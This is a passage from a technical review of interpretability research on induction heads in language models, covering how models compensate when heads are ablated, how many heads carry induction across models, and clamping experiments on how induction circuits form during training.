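$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons no longer favour either answer, and −1 when they fully favour the wrong one. The slope γ is negative for a component that works against the main neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons, while the remaining 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values between them fairly well.

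This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models. Reduced opposition doesn't explain all of the compensation, though, because the clearest counterweights in each model opposed the correct verdict when the model was intact and supported it once the main signal was weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights.

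In their true-or-false task, they attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the experiments are hard to compare. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a nearly identical statement probably changes the length of the residual stream much less than replacing a whole head's output with output from unrelated text.

Components often counteract each other even in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. Weakening the previous layer's output also weakens the reversal. GPT-2 did not show this pattern between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain that model's backup name movers.

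*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As more retrieval heads were removed, backup heads contributed more. At the same time, other heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost entirely stopped doing so. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not make those backup heads respond. Whatever triggers them seems to involve other routes through the model.

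### What the experimenter puts in the head's place

Zero, mean and resampling ablation can give different results for the same component. Yavuz reports an extreme case from a test with questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their average, or with their values on other questions, had almost no effect either, because these neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The model depended on that constant value, but the neurons apparently carried no information about the particular city.

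The framework of Ahmad and colleagues helps explain such differences. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction between them. Setting it to 0 moves it past the false value, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. On their scale, where the true value is 1 and the false value is −1, zero ablation gives −2. Resampling may give anything from no change to a complete reversal, depending on the text that supplies the new value.

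Zero ablation also affects the rescaling most. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Setting another head's output in that layer to zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been helping. No attention or feed-forward layer reads this head's output, so only the rescaling could have caused the rise.

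For induction heads on random tokens, the main risk with resampling is that the replacement output may confidently predict another token. In the four-head example, zeroing two heads leaves the correct token with a probability of 31%. If their outputs instead come from another text, both heads add 5 to the logit of the same wrong token, and the probability falls to 23%. With three heads resampled, it falls to 0.005%, compared with 0.3% when they are zeroed. Averages over many random texts would favour no particular token, so mean ablation should come closer to removing the prediction without adding a false one.

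### Telling redundancy from compensation

Since the overall loss can't separate redundancy from compensation, an experimenter has to compare three runs:

1. Run the intact model, and record every component's output and the final scaling factor.
2. Remove the head and let everything else respond.
3. Remove the head again, but hold the other components and the scaling factor at their recorded values.

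If removing a head does equal damage whether the remaining heads are free to respond or frozen, their responses make no net difference. If the frozen model does much worse, those responses were helping preserve the prediction by compensating for the lost head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses this kind of comparison, with a no-response baseline.

| Measurement | Plain redundancy | Compensation |
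|---|---|---|
| Survivors' contributions after the removal | Unchanged | Higher, or less negative |
| Fall in the correct logit | Equal to the head's own contribution | Smaller than that contribution |
| Effect of freezing the survivors | None | More damage |
| Logit damage from removing several heads together | About the sum of the single removals | More than the sum |

Removing a head can damage some later components while others compensate. Freezing all the later components prevents both effects, so the comparison gives only the net effect. Freezing only the suspected backups is more informative. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name movers and held the suspected backups at their original outputs, the preference for the correct name fell sharply, which shows that changes in the backups had been preserving much of that preference.

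To find the suspects, they measured how much the effect of removing each head grew after they had already removed the main heads. For a candidate head *u* and a set of removed heads *S*, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, with } S \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where ℰ is the size of the change in the model's output. This score ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model managed 67%, which is unsurprising, because a completely dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the same score ranked the known backups above other heads only 40% of the time. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, and not to damage in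 general.

### What is known about induction heads

The results on compensation mostly concern moving names, recalling facts and judging statements. Rushing and Nanda remark anecdotally, without measurements, that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be self-repaired. They suggest that these heads' functions may be so basic that the model always relies on certain heads to perform them. Their method would not suit previous-token heads, because it measures direct effects on the logits, while a previous-token head matters mainly through the keys of later heads.

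Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for the circuits that five pretrained Pythia models use to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Repeated searches of the same model found different sets of connections that performed the same computation. The researchers suggest that many connections are individually dispensable because information can take redundant or compensatory routes, but their searches don't distinguish between the two.

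Compensation is at least possible in GPT-2 small, because its five induction heads are in layers 5 to 7 and four more layers follow them. It seems likely to involve reduced suppression. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work on a GPT-2 head that suppresses whichever token the model currently favours. An induction head that raises the logit of B should increase this suppression, so removing the induction head should reduce it. The logit of B would then fall by less than the induction head had contributed, even if no other induction head changed its behaviour.

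## How many heads carry induction in pretrained models

Removing heads in groups avoids the main problem with single removals, which is that the remaining heads can compensate for the missing one. Researchers have done this in models from GPT-2 to Llama, and their counts range from two heads to several hundred. Some of this variation comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from how hard the copying test is and whether the count includes the heads that supply information to the induction heads.

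### Thirty connected heads in GPT-2 small

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes a group removal in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The weights alone determined the groups, in three steps:

1. Compute the K-, Q- and V-composition scores of every pair of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. This gives 28,512 possible connections.
2. Compare each score with those of other pairs that have the same type of composition and are the same number of layers apart. Keep the 1,051 connections that are exceptionally strong for their kind.
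3. Run a standard clustering algorithm, which groups heads that have more connections with one another than chance would predict.

The algorithm found five groups. The five heads with the highest induction scores all fell into one group of 30. They stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds, although the group boundaries shifted somewhat.

The experiment then removed parts of this group by mean ablation and measured how much of the induction gain each removal destroyed. For comparison, it removed five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The last column gives the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

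| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Random sets (median) | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | +0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | +0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | +0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | +0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | +0.51 |

The random sets rule out the possibility that GPT-2 would stop copying after losing any 30 heads from those layers. They are a weaker check on the grouping itself, because random heads tend to have few connections with one another. The experiment did not remove any of the other four groups, which would have shown whether losing any closely connected group does similar damage. The effect of removal also varied between random sets. Removing one set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1% of the gain, more than removing the 24 group members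 did, possibly because the set included some of the top five induction heads.

### Heads in parallel and heads in sequence

The effects in the table don't add up. Removing head 4.11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain and removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5%, which sums to 15.4%, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%. The mismatch runs in the other direction for the top five heads and the remaining 25, whose separate effects sum to 133.7%, while removing the whole group destroys 94.7%.

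A circuit in which two interchangeable previous-token heads feed one induction head would show both patterns. The previous-token heads work in parallel, so removing both does more damage than the sum of the single removals. The induction head works in sequence with them, so removing it stops induction completely, as does removing both previous-token heads. These two effects add up to 200% because each removal breaks the same circuit at a different point.

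*The Communication Map* interprets the 25 remaining heads as "redundant machinery". The figures are good evidence that head 4.11 and the other 24 can largely replace one another, but much weaker evidence that these heads copy tokens, since removing them may only cut off information the top five need to find a match. The group of 30 is therefore better treated as an estimate of the whole chain than as a count of induction heads.

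Other parts of the model must do some copying, though, because with the top five heads removed, the correct token was still about 130 times as probable on the second copy of the block as on the first. Some of the 24 may be weaker induction heads that narrowly missed the top five.

Feed-forward neurons also contribute, so even a complete list of heads would leave out part of the circuit. *The Communication Map* ranked GPT-2's neurons by how well their output aligns with the inputs of the top five heads. Removing the first 100 reduced the gain by only 0.6%, but removing the first 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) reduced it by 19.5%. Removing matched random sets of 1,000 reduced it by 0.1%.

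### What a fixed cut of five shows in larger models

The same procedure gave very different results for the top five heads in other models. The last two columns give the median effect of removing random sets as large as the group. In one case the sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the group, and in the other they contain only heads from outside it. (The figure of 2.9% for GPT-2 small comes from a separate set of random draws.)

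| Model | All heads | Top five destroy | Group size | Group destroys | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
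| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing almost any 32 heads from GPT-Neo-125M ruins its copying, so it is best left out of the comparison. Among the GPT-2 models, the top five heads seem to matter far less as the model grows. Larger models may spread induction over many more heads, but these figures are weaker evidence for that than they appear.

One problem is that removing five heads from each model takes out a smaller share of the larger ones, 3.5% of all heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. Matching the 3.5% share would mean removing about 13 heads from the medium model and 25 from the large one, and the published removals don't include sets of those sizes. If the number of induction heads grows even roughly in line with the total, removing five will leave more of them in a larger model.

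A loss-based measure also hardly registers the early stages of damage. Removing the top five heads from GPT-2 medium raised the loss on the second copy from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 82% to 54%. This change is substantial, but it amounts to only 4.7% of a gain of 12.40 nats. In GPT-2 small, this probability fell from 81% to 0.05%. The models clearly differ, but the 4.7% figure understates how much the medium model's top five heads matter.

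Pythia-2.8B also doesn't fit the trend. Its top five heads are only 0.5% of the total, yet they account for 41.3% of the gain, much more than in either of the larger GPT-2 models. So size can't be the only thing that determines how evenly a model spreads induction across its heads. The GPT-2 and Pythia families also differ in training data, position encoding and layer arrangement, and these results can't separate the effects of those differences.

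The group sizes are an even less reliable guide. GPT-2 large's group contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it added 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 120. Even the first copy of the random block became harder to predict. The result of 108.5% means that the second copy had a higher loss than the first, so the experiment reflects general damage to the model more than the loss of an induction circuit.

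GPT-2 medium provides the best evidence of a distributed circuit in a larger model. Removing 47 heads, or 12% of the total, destroyed 93.4% of the gain and left the first-copy loss almost unchanged, while removing random sets of heads destroyed 2%. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 heads. Removing the same number from the 581 heads outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the gain. This is strong evidence that the necessary heads are inside the group, but most of its members may have nothing to do with induction.

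### Counts from completing a single pair

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports far smaller numbers. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, and ends with A again. The model succeeds only if it ranks B above every other token.

To choose which heads to remove, Xu divides each head's attention to B by a baseline for other positions and selects the heads whose ratio exceeds a threshold. In the written formula, the baseline is the share each position would get if the head attended evenly. With 256 tokens, this would limit the ratio to about 256, but some reported ratios for previous-token heads are in the millions, so the calculation seems to use the head's actual attention to other positions instead. If that remaining attention is evenly spread, a ratio of 50 means that about 16% of the head's attention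 goes to B.

| Model | All heads | Accuracy when intact | Accuracy after removing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 0.85% (3 heads), 0.10% (8), 0% (11) |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads), 0.05% (6), 0% (11) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% (2 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4.80% | 0% (4 heads) |

OLMo and OLMoE are open language models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

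Xu concludes that a small circuit of 3 to 11 heads carries induction, and that its size doesn't grow in proportion to the number of heads in the model. However, the count of 11 for Pythia 410M is not an independent finding, because Xu chose the threshold of 50 on the basis that removing all heads above it brought that model's accuracy to zero. The three-head set was left over from an earlier attempt and was not the top three by ratio, so the sequence of 3, 8 and 11 doesn't remove heads strictly in order of strength.

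Xu checked thresholds between 2 and 100 for the three models with about a billion active parameters, and this part of the result holds up better. OLMo 1B's accuracy reached its floor with two heads and OLMoE's with four, while Pythia 1B needed about six for nearly the whole effect.

The random controls gave inconsistent results. Removing random heads from the same layers left Pythia 1B's accuracy at 4.40% and raised OLMo 1B's to 2.20%, but cut OLMoE's by nearly three-quarters, to 1.30%. Each figure comes from one random draw. When Xu repeated the control nine times for the 11-head removal in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. Removing some sets of random heads therefore caused most of the accuracy loss seen when the induction heads were removed, while removing others made the model nine times as accurate.

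The OLMoE result has better support from ordinary text. Where the next token had appeared earlier, removing the four heads lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. This shows that the heads matter a good deal for copying in real text, but it doesn't measure what share of the copying they do.

The count also covers only heads that attend to B. Xu separately removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each of these three models, and accuracy fell to 0% in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE. The random-control figures for this test appear to be reused from the induction-head test, since they are identical even though the removed sets are larger and lie partly in other layers. Still, the small circuits are roughly four times as large if the whole chain is counted, as it is in the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small.

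### One model, two verdicts

Both approaches have been applied to Pythia-160m. Xu removed heads 5.0 and 8.2, and accuracy fell from 4.7% to 0.05%, or from 94 correct sequences to one. Both heads are also among the top five in *The Communication Map*, where removing all five left 40% of the induction gain. How much of induction these heads appear to carry therefore depends on the measure.

Differences in test difficulty explain most of this disagreement. In a repeated block, the model has a long run of matching tokens, and many heads can attend to the right position. In Xu's test, only one token matches, and the model must rank B above some 50,000 alternatives. Most models fail on more than 95% of these sequences even when intact.

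When accuracy is this low, a moderate loss of induction can look like a total one. Suppose the margin between B's logit and the highest other logit is normally distributed across sequences, with a mean of −3.6 and a standard deviation of 2. B then ranks first in 3.6% of sequences. If removing some heads lowers every margin by 3 logits, B ranks first in only 0.05%, whether induction had contributed 3 logits in total or 10. An accuracy of zero therefore shows that the model no longer ranks B first, but the model may still give B a much higher probability than it would without the earlier pair.

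A test that leaves little margin also makes single heads look more important. Xu ran the same task on a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture, which reached 16.1% accuracy. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A few heads probably contribute the most, and many others contribute less or can supply the same information. The model needs those few heads when the evidence for B is weak, but can partly do without them when the evidence is very strong. Neither approach has shown that a few heads are sufficient. Showing this would require a version of the keep-one test on a task that the intact model performs easily.

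Another of Xu's experiments shows that a search for a small circuit can miss important heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the text states a secret code and later asks for it. The search found a different set of four to six heads in each run. In one run, removing the four heads it found, all in late layers, lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing instead four first-layer heads that the search had found only in a different run lowered it to 25.1%. There was no random control in the first layer, so removing any four heads there might have had the same effect, but the four late-layer heads were clearly not the whole circuit.

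### Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Removing heads one by one in order of induction score until the copying stops would avoid the problem of a fixed cutoff. Bajaj and colleagues did something close to this with 1 to 300 heads in versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Their prompt lists 500 common words in random order, then repeats the middle word. They measured the probability of the word that followed it in the list.

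In the instruction-tuned Mistral, this probability was 4.3% with one head removed, 2.4% with 20, 3.3% with 40 and 1.4% with 100, after which it hardly changed. Qwen's fell much faster, from 0.42% with one head removed to 0.014% with 30. Llama's was about 0.065% throughout, below the 0.2% that an even split among the 500 words would give, so we can't infer from it how many heads Llama uses for induction. Removing random heads usually raised the probability, as it sometimes did in Xu's controls. This suggests that in an intact model other heads compete with induction when only one token matches.

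Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the circuit is distributed throughout the depth of the model, because they found that removing a given number of heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from across all layers. This comparison is partly biased toward that conclusion, because restricting the removal to half the layers leaves high-scoring heads in the other half intact.

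The ranking of heads may also be unreliable. The induction score averaged between 0.26 and 0.54 across all heads, depending on the model, and varied little between heads. Under the common threshold of 0.3, most of the base Llama model's heads would count as induction heads. It seems more likely that the score measured something broader than induction here. If so, some of the gradual decline may come from removing heads in a fairly arbitrary order.

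*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found a much sharper drop in Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to label short strings as patterned ("XHXH") or not ("ZEWF") after ten labelled examples. Removing the head with the highest score made little difference, but removing three or more reduced the share of patterned strings that Llama labelled correctly by about 75%. Qwen2.5-7B's performance declined more smoothly.

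This is not good evidence that three of Llama's 1,024 heads carry induction. Removing three heads made the model better at labelling the strings without a pattern, so it may partly have switched from favouring one label to favouring the other. Doan and colleagues also found broken outputs when they removed more heads. The task requires the model to recognise a type of pattern across examples rather than repeat a particular token, and the heads needed for that may not be the ones that matter most for copying.

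### Copies or specialists

If parallel induction heads were identical, their number would affect only the strength of the prediction, but if they perform different parts of the task, removing one could also change what the model predicts. These cases are hard to distinguish using a block of tokens repeated once, because each token has only one earlier occurrence to attend to.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, used a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. They examined a cluster of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With several earlier occurrences available, the heads chose differently:

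- Head 1 attended mainly to the most recent repetition.
- Head 4 divided its attention about equally among all of them.
- Head 6 preferred the first.
- Head 7 also attended to all of them, and to the words around each match.

These preferences don't matter when every repetition continues the same way. But suppose A is followed by B early in a document and by C later. A head that attends more to the first occurrence of A would copy B, and one that attends more to the latest would copy C. Removing either head might shift probability from one continuation to the other. An experimenter who measured only the loss on repeated blocks would miss this shift and see the heads as redundant.

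Some of the heads also used more context than the current word. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the line and repeated each three times in mixed order. Head 7 at first attended to all the earlier versions, but later mostly to the one that matched the current version.

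Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns this as it processes the text, perhaps from its prediction errors. A simpler explanation is that it matches more than one token at a time, as the induction heads in Redwood Research's model seem to. The versions contain the same words in different orders, so a match on two or three consecutive words would usually identify the right one. The first appearance of each version has no earlier match, which would explain some of the initial spread. Saanum and Schulz's only evidence is attention patterns, which show that the heads attend to different positions but not how much each head affects the model's output.

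Other heads seem to combine induction with another function. Head 11.14 of Pythia 410M attends most strongly to the first token, with a ratio of 287 on Xu's measure, but it also has an induction ratio of 124. A search that gave each head a single label would classify it as a first-token head, yet removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the pair-completion test.

Xu calls such heads multi-purpose, although the two patterns could also belong to one function. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads tend to attend to a token at the start of the text when they have no match. A head that attended to B in some of the 2,000 sequences and to the first token in the rest would therefore score highly for both patterns. This would fit a model that fails on 96% of the sequences, and one could check it by measuring the head's attention separately for the sequences where the model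 succeeds. In either case, the number of induction heads depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses, since many heads do some induction without specialising in it. Heads that copy by meaning instead of by exact token would need a different test.

### What changes the number

The clearest evidence that design affects the number of induction heads comes from Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They gave a language model a separate component for copying, which attends to earlier positions and assigns probability directly to the tokens found there. The model's prediction is a mixture:

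$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here p_vocab is the usual distribution over the vocabulary, and p_copy(v) is the component's total attention to earlier occurrences of token *v*. The model learns when to copy by adjusting λ at each position.

Godey and Artzi trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without this component, under otherwise identical settings. On a block of 64 random tokens repeated once, the models with it had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while those without it had 13 to 15. The models with fewer induction heads also copied better, so the number of such heads does not measure how well a model performs induction.

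The models in each pair differed only in this component, so adding it probably caused the reduction. The reason is less certain. Godey and Artzi think the new component takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. This is plausible, since the component has to find the same position that an induction head would. They also show that it gives the rest of the network a stronger training signal than the usual output layer does, and that blocking this signal removes most of the performance benefit. That helps explain why the models copy better, but it is not a direct test of why fewer induction heads form.

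Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method from the DeepSeek models, may also affect where induction heads are. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) studied a 114-million-parameter model that uses this method. Each layer compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector, here 128 numbers, and all heads in the layer build their values and most of their keys from it. The study identified five of the model's 192 heads as induction heads, all in layer 12 of 24.

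S and colleagues propose that the compression causes this clustering. Since an induction head's keys and values come mostly from the same compressed vector, it may be efficient for the model to prepare that vector for induction in only one layer. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture. They trained one model once, without an otherwise identical model with standard attention for comparison.

The five heads' low induction scores are another reason for caution. They range from 0.19 to 0.25, so none would count under the threshold of 0.3 that Godey and Artzi used. They are also hard to compare with other scores because they came from short passages of children's stories instead of repeated random tokens. Clustering can evidently happen without this kind of compression, since the heads that Saanum and Schulz studied in Qwen2.5-1.5B also share a layer and that model doesn't use it.

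The differences between Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE are even harder to explain, because the models differ in both architecture and training data. Xu has some evidence that changing the data matters little once the heads exist. The 124-million-parameter model had five heads above the threshold of 50 after training on one dataset, and the same five after further training on another. But both datasets were ordinary English web text and the second stage was short, so this doesn't show whether training on different data from the start would have changed the number of heads.

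## Three subcircuits that learn together during training

The number of induction heads in a trained model partly reflects how they formed during training, and they do not form at a steady rate. In Singh and colleagues' image-labelling model, the loss falls early on, stays flat for a long time, and then drops almost to zero as the induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues found a similar drop in language models. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so this sudden drop needs an explanation.

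The usual explanation is that an induction head and a previous-token head are useless without each other, so improving one barely lowers the loss until the other exists. Singh and colleagues retrained their model many times with parts of the circuit already in place, and concluded that three parts have to develop together. The third part copies the label to the output, a step most earlier work had treated as easy.

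Before the plateau, the model learns to divide its probability equally between the two labels in the sequence. This puts the plateau at a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas guessing evenly among all five labels would give ln 5, or 1.61 nats. First-layer heads seem partly responsible for this early progress. Cutting their direct connection to the output raised the loss before the drop, although the finished model hardly uses that connection.

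### Why a product is slow to learn

To show how interacting parts could produce such a curve, Singh and colleagues extended a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris. Three vectors *a*, *b* and *c* start near zero, and training adjusts them until the products of their entries match those of three target vectors, marked with asterisks:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

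Each vector represents one part of a circuit. Multiplying them models how each part is useless without the others, because the product is zero if any vector is zero.

Gradient descent moves each entry in proportion to the slope of the loss. For an entry of *a*, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = -\sum_{j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right) b_j c_k$$

Every term contains *b_j c_k*, so the slope is zero whenever *b* and *c* are zero, however wrong *a* is. The same holds for the other two vectors, so when all three are zero, the loss is flat in every direction even though it is far from its minimum.

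A flat point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Second derivatives usually settle the matter, and with two vectors they reveal a saddle. With three vectors they are all zero as well, so the proof compares small steps directly:

1. Choose one nonzero entry from each target vector, and call their product *T*.
2. Move the matching entries of *a*, *b* and *c* from zero to ε times their targets, where ε is small and positive. Their product is now ε³*T*, and every other product is still zero.
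3. The loss changes by ½(*T* − ε³*T*)² − ½*T*², which equals −ε³*T*² + ½ε⁶*T*². For small ε the first term dominates, so the loss falls by about ε³*T*².
4. Reverse the sign of the step in *a*. The product becomes −ε³*T*, and the loss rises by about ε³*T*².

The start is therefore a saddle point that is hard to leave, because a step of ε = 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.001*T*². With two vectors, the reduction would be proportional to ε², and each additional vector adds another factor of ε.

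Real training starts near the saddle, not exactly on it, so it escapes, but slowly. This is easiest to see with a single number in place of each vector. In this invented example, all three targets are 1, every number being learned starts at 0.01, and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Fixed at the target | Left to learn | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
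| Nothing | *a*, *b* and *c* | 99 |
| *c* | *a* and *b* | 4.6 |
| *b* and *c* | *a* | 0.7 |

When *a*, *b* and *c* are all learned, their product takes about 95 units of time to reach 1% of its target, and less than 4 more to reach 50%. The loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly, although the learning rule never changes. When *b* and *c* are fixed, *a* closes a constant share of its remaining distance to the target in each unit of time, so the loss declines exponentially from the start.

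Singh and colleagues used this contrast as a test for real networks. If training still shows a plateau when some parts are fixed, the rest probably include at least two parts that depend on each other. A smooth exponential decline suggests that only one part is left.

### Five computations, and how to supply them

To apply the test, they divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
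2. The same head copies that token into the residual stream at the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right dimensions of the stream.
4. The second-layer head matches the query to a key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

The first two steps make up a previous-token head, and the other three make up an induction head. The steps group differently by function. Finding the right label takes steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the query and key part of step 3. Copying the label takes step 5 and the value part of step 3.

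Clamping supplies some of these computations throughout training. At every step, the experimenter overwrites chosen activations with the values a perfect circuit would produce, and gradient descent trains the rest of the model. The idea comes from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to switch particular neurons on and off. Researchers can use clamping to study how the remaining parts learn when the others are already in place, whereas an ablation after training shows what the finished model depends on.

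Fixing weights instead of activations is simpler but gives misleading results. Singh and colleagues took trained first layers from three networks with different random initializations and trained a new second layer on top of each, always starting from the same random weights. The second layer learned much faster on the first layer from its own network's initialization than on the other two, although all three contained previous-token heads. Networks evidently write the previous token to different dimensions of the residual stream, so one network's first layer may not suit another's second layer.

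### What each clamp does to the loss

For the main experiments, the researchers left only head 3 active in the second layer, since one head is enough to produce the plateau and the drop. The table lists the clamps in the order they tried them. (The lengths of the drops are approximate.)

| Supplied by the clamp | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | Plateau, then a drop over 200,000 sequences |
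| Attention to the previous token | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token head | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop over 75,000 sequences |
| Everything needed to find the label | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline |
| Copying the label | Everything needed to find it | Short plateau, then a drop over 50,000 sequences |
| The previous-token head and copying | Query-key matching in the second layer | Close to exponential |

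The first clamp forces one first-layer head to put all its attention on the previous token. Researchers often track this attention pattern as a sign that induction is developing, yet clamping one head, or even several, hardly changed the course of training. Clamping all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some first-layer heads normally help with copying and the clamp stopped them. The finished model's V-composition fits that explanation, but the researchers did not test it further.

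Supplying the whole previous-token head takes two passes through the network. If the sequence is A 0 B 1 A, the second layer receives A A 0 B A in the first pass. Each label's position then holds the image before it, and the final position still holds the image to be matched. The model computes its attention weights from this input and saves them. In the second pass, the second layer receives the original sequence and uses the saved weights to copy from it.

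The researchers supplied everything needed to find the label by setting head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. For copying, they bypassed the head's output and used its matching scores for the two labels in the sequence as the model's logits for those labels. They set the logit for every other label to minus one billion.

In a further experiment, the researchers clamped one second-layer head to split its attention between the correct and wrong labels, for example 70% to 30%, and left the other heads free to learn. As they weakened the preference for the correct label, the smooth decline slowed, and with an even split the usual plateau returned. But clamping the head entirely to the wrong label also produced smooth learning. In that case, the network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" sometimes appears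 in ordinary training when the task has only two labels, so even a small model can learn to use an attention head in more than one way for the same task.

### Three functions, not three heads

From these curves, Singh and colleagues concluded that three interacting subcircuits mainly determine when the loss drops:

- Subcircuit A attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- Subcircuit B matches the induction head's query to the right key.
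- Subcircuit C copies the label to the output.

The three subcircuits are functions, and their number does not determine how many heads a model uses. In the simplest circuit, one previous-token head performs A and one induction head performs both B and C. In the full model, three previous-token heads share A, eight induction heads share B and C, and other first-layer heads contribute to C.

The evidence is strongest for copying. The plateau remained when the researchers supplied only the previous-token head, and disappeared when they also supplied matching or copying. This suggests that the two heads' dependence on each other was not the only obstacle. Subcircuit A has less direct support. No clamp left it to learn alone, so the experiments don't show whether attending to the previous token and copying it forward also depend on each other. The researchers judged the shape of the curves by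 eye, and described the last curve only as "more exponential". They report that the main clamping results held for five random starting points.

### More images and more labels

If the subcircuits are separate parts of the learning problem, some changes to the data should make one part harder without affecting another. Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes and, separately, the number of labels. In ordinary training, either change delayed the drop in loss. They then repeated the training with two subcircuits clamped at a time.

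With more classes, the model took longer to learn query-key matching but not copying. With more labels, it took much longer to learn copying, but about as long as before to learn matching. This makes sense because telling more classes apart requires more precise matching, and handling more labels requires more precise copying. When the researchers supplied only the previous-token head and let matching and copying develop together, both changes caused delays, and the researchers could no longer tell from the curves which subcircuit was responsible.

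The clamps partly account for this neat separation. In the matching-only runs, the keys at the label positions contain images and the matching scores directly become the logits. The labels play almost no part, so adding more of them could hardly have slowed the matching. The more informative finding is that copying became much slower with more labels even when attention was perfect. A model can therefore be late to perform induction because it has trouble producing the right output, even if it attends to the right place.

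Singh and colleagues suggest that larger vocabularies might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. This extrapolates far beyond a task with a handful of labels. Even in the small model, learning 15 labels sometimes took no longer than learning 10 in ordinary training, depending on the random starting point.

### Why saved checkpoints show something else

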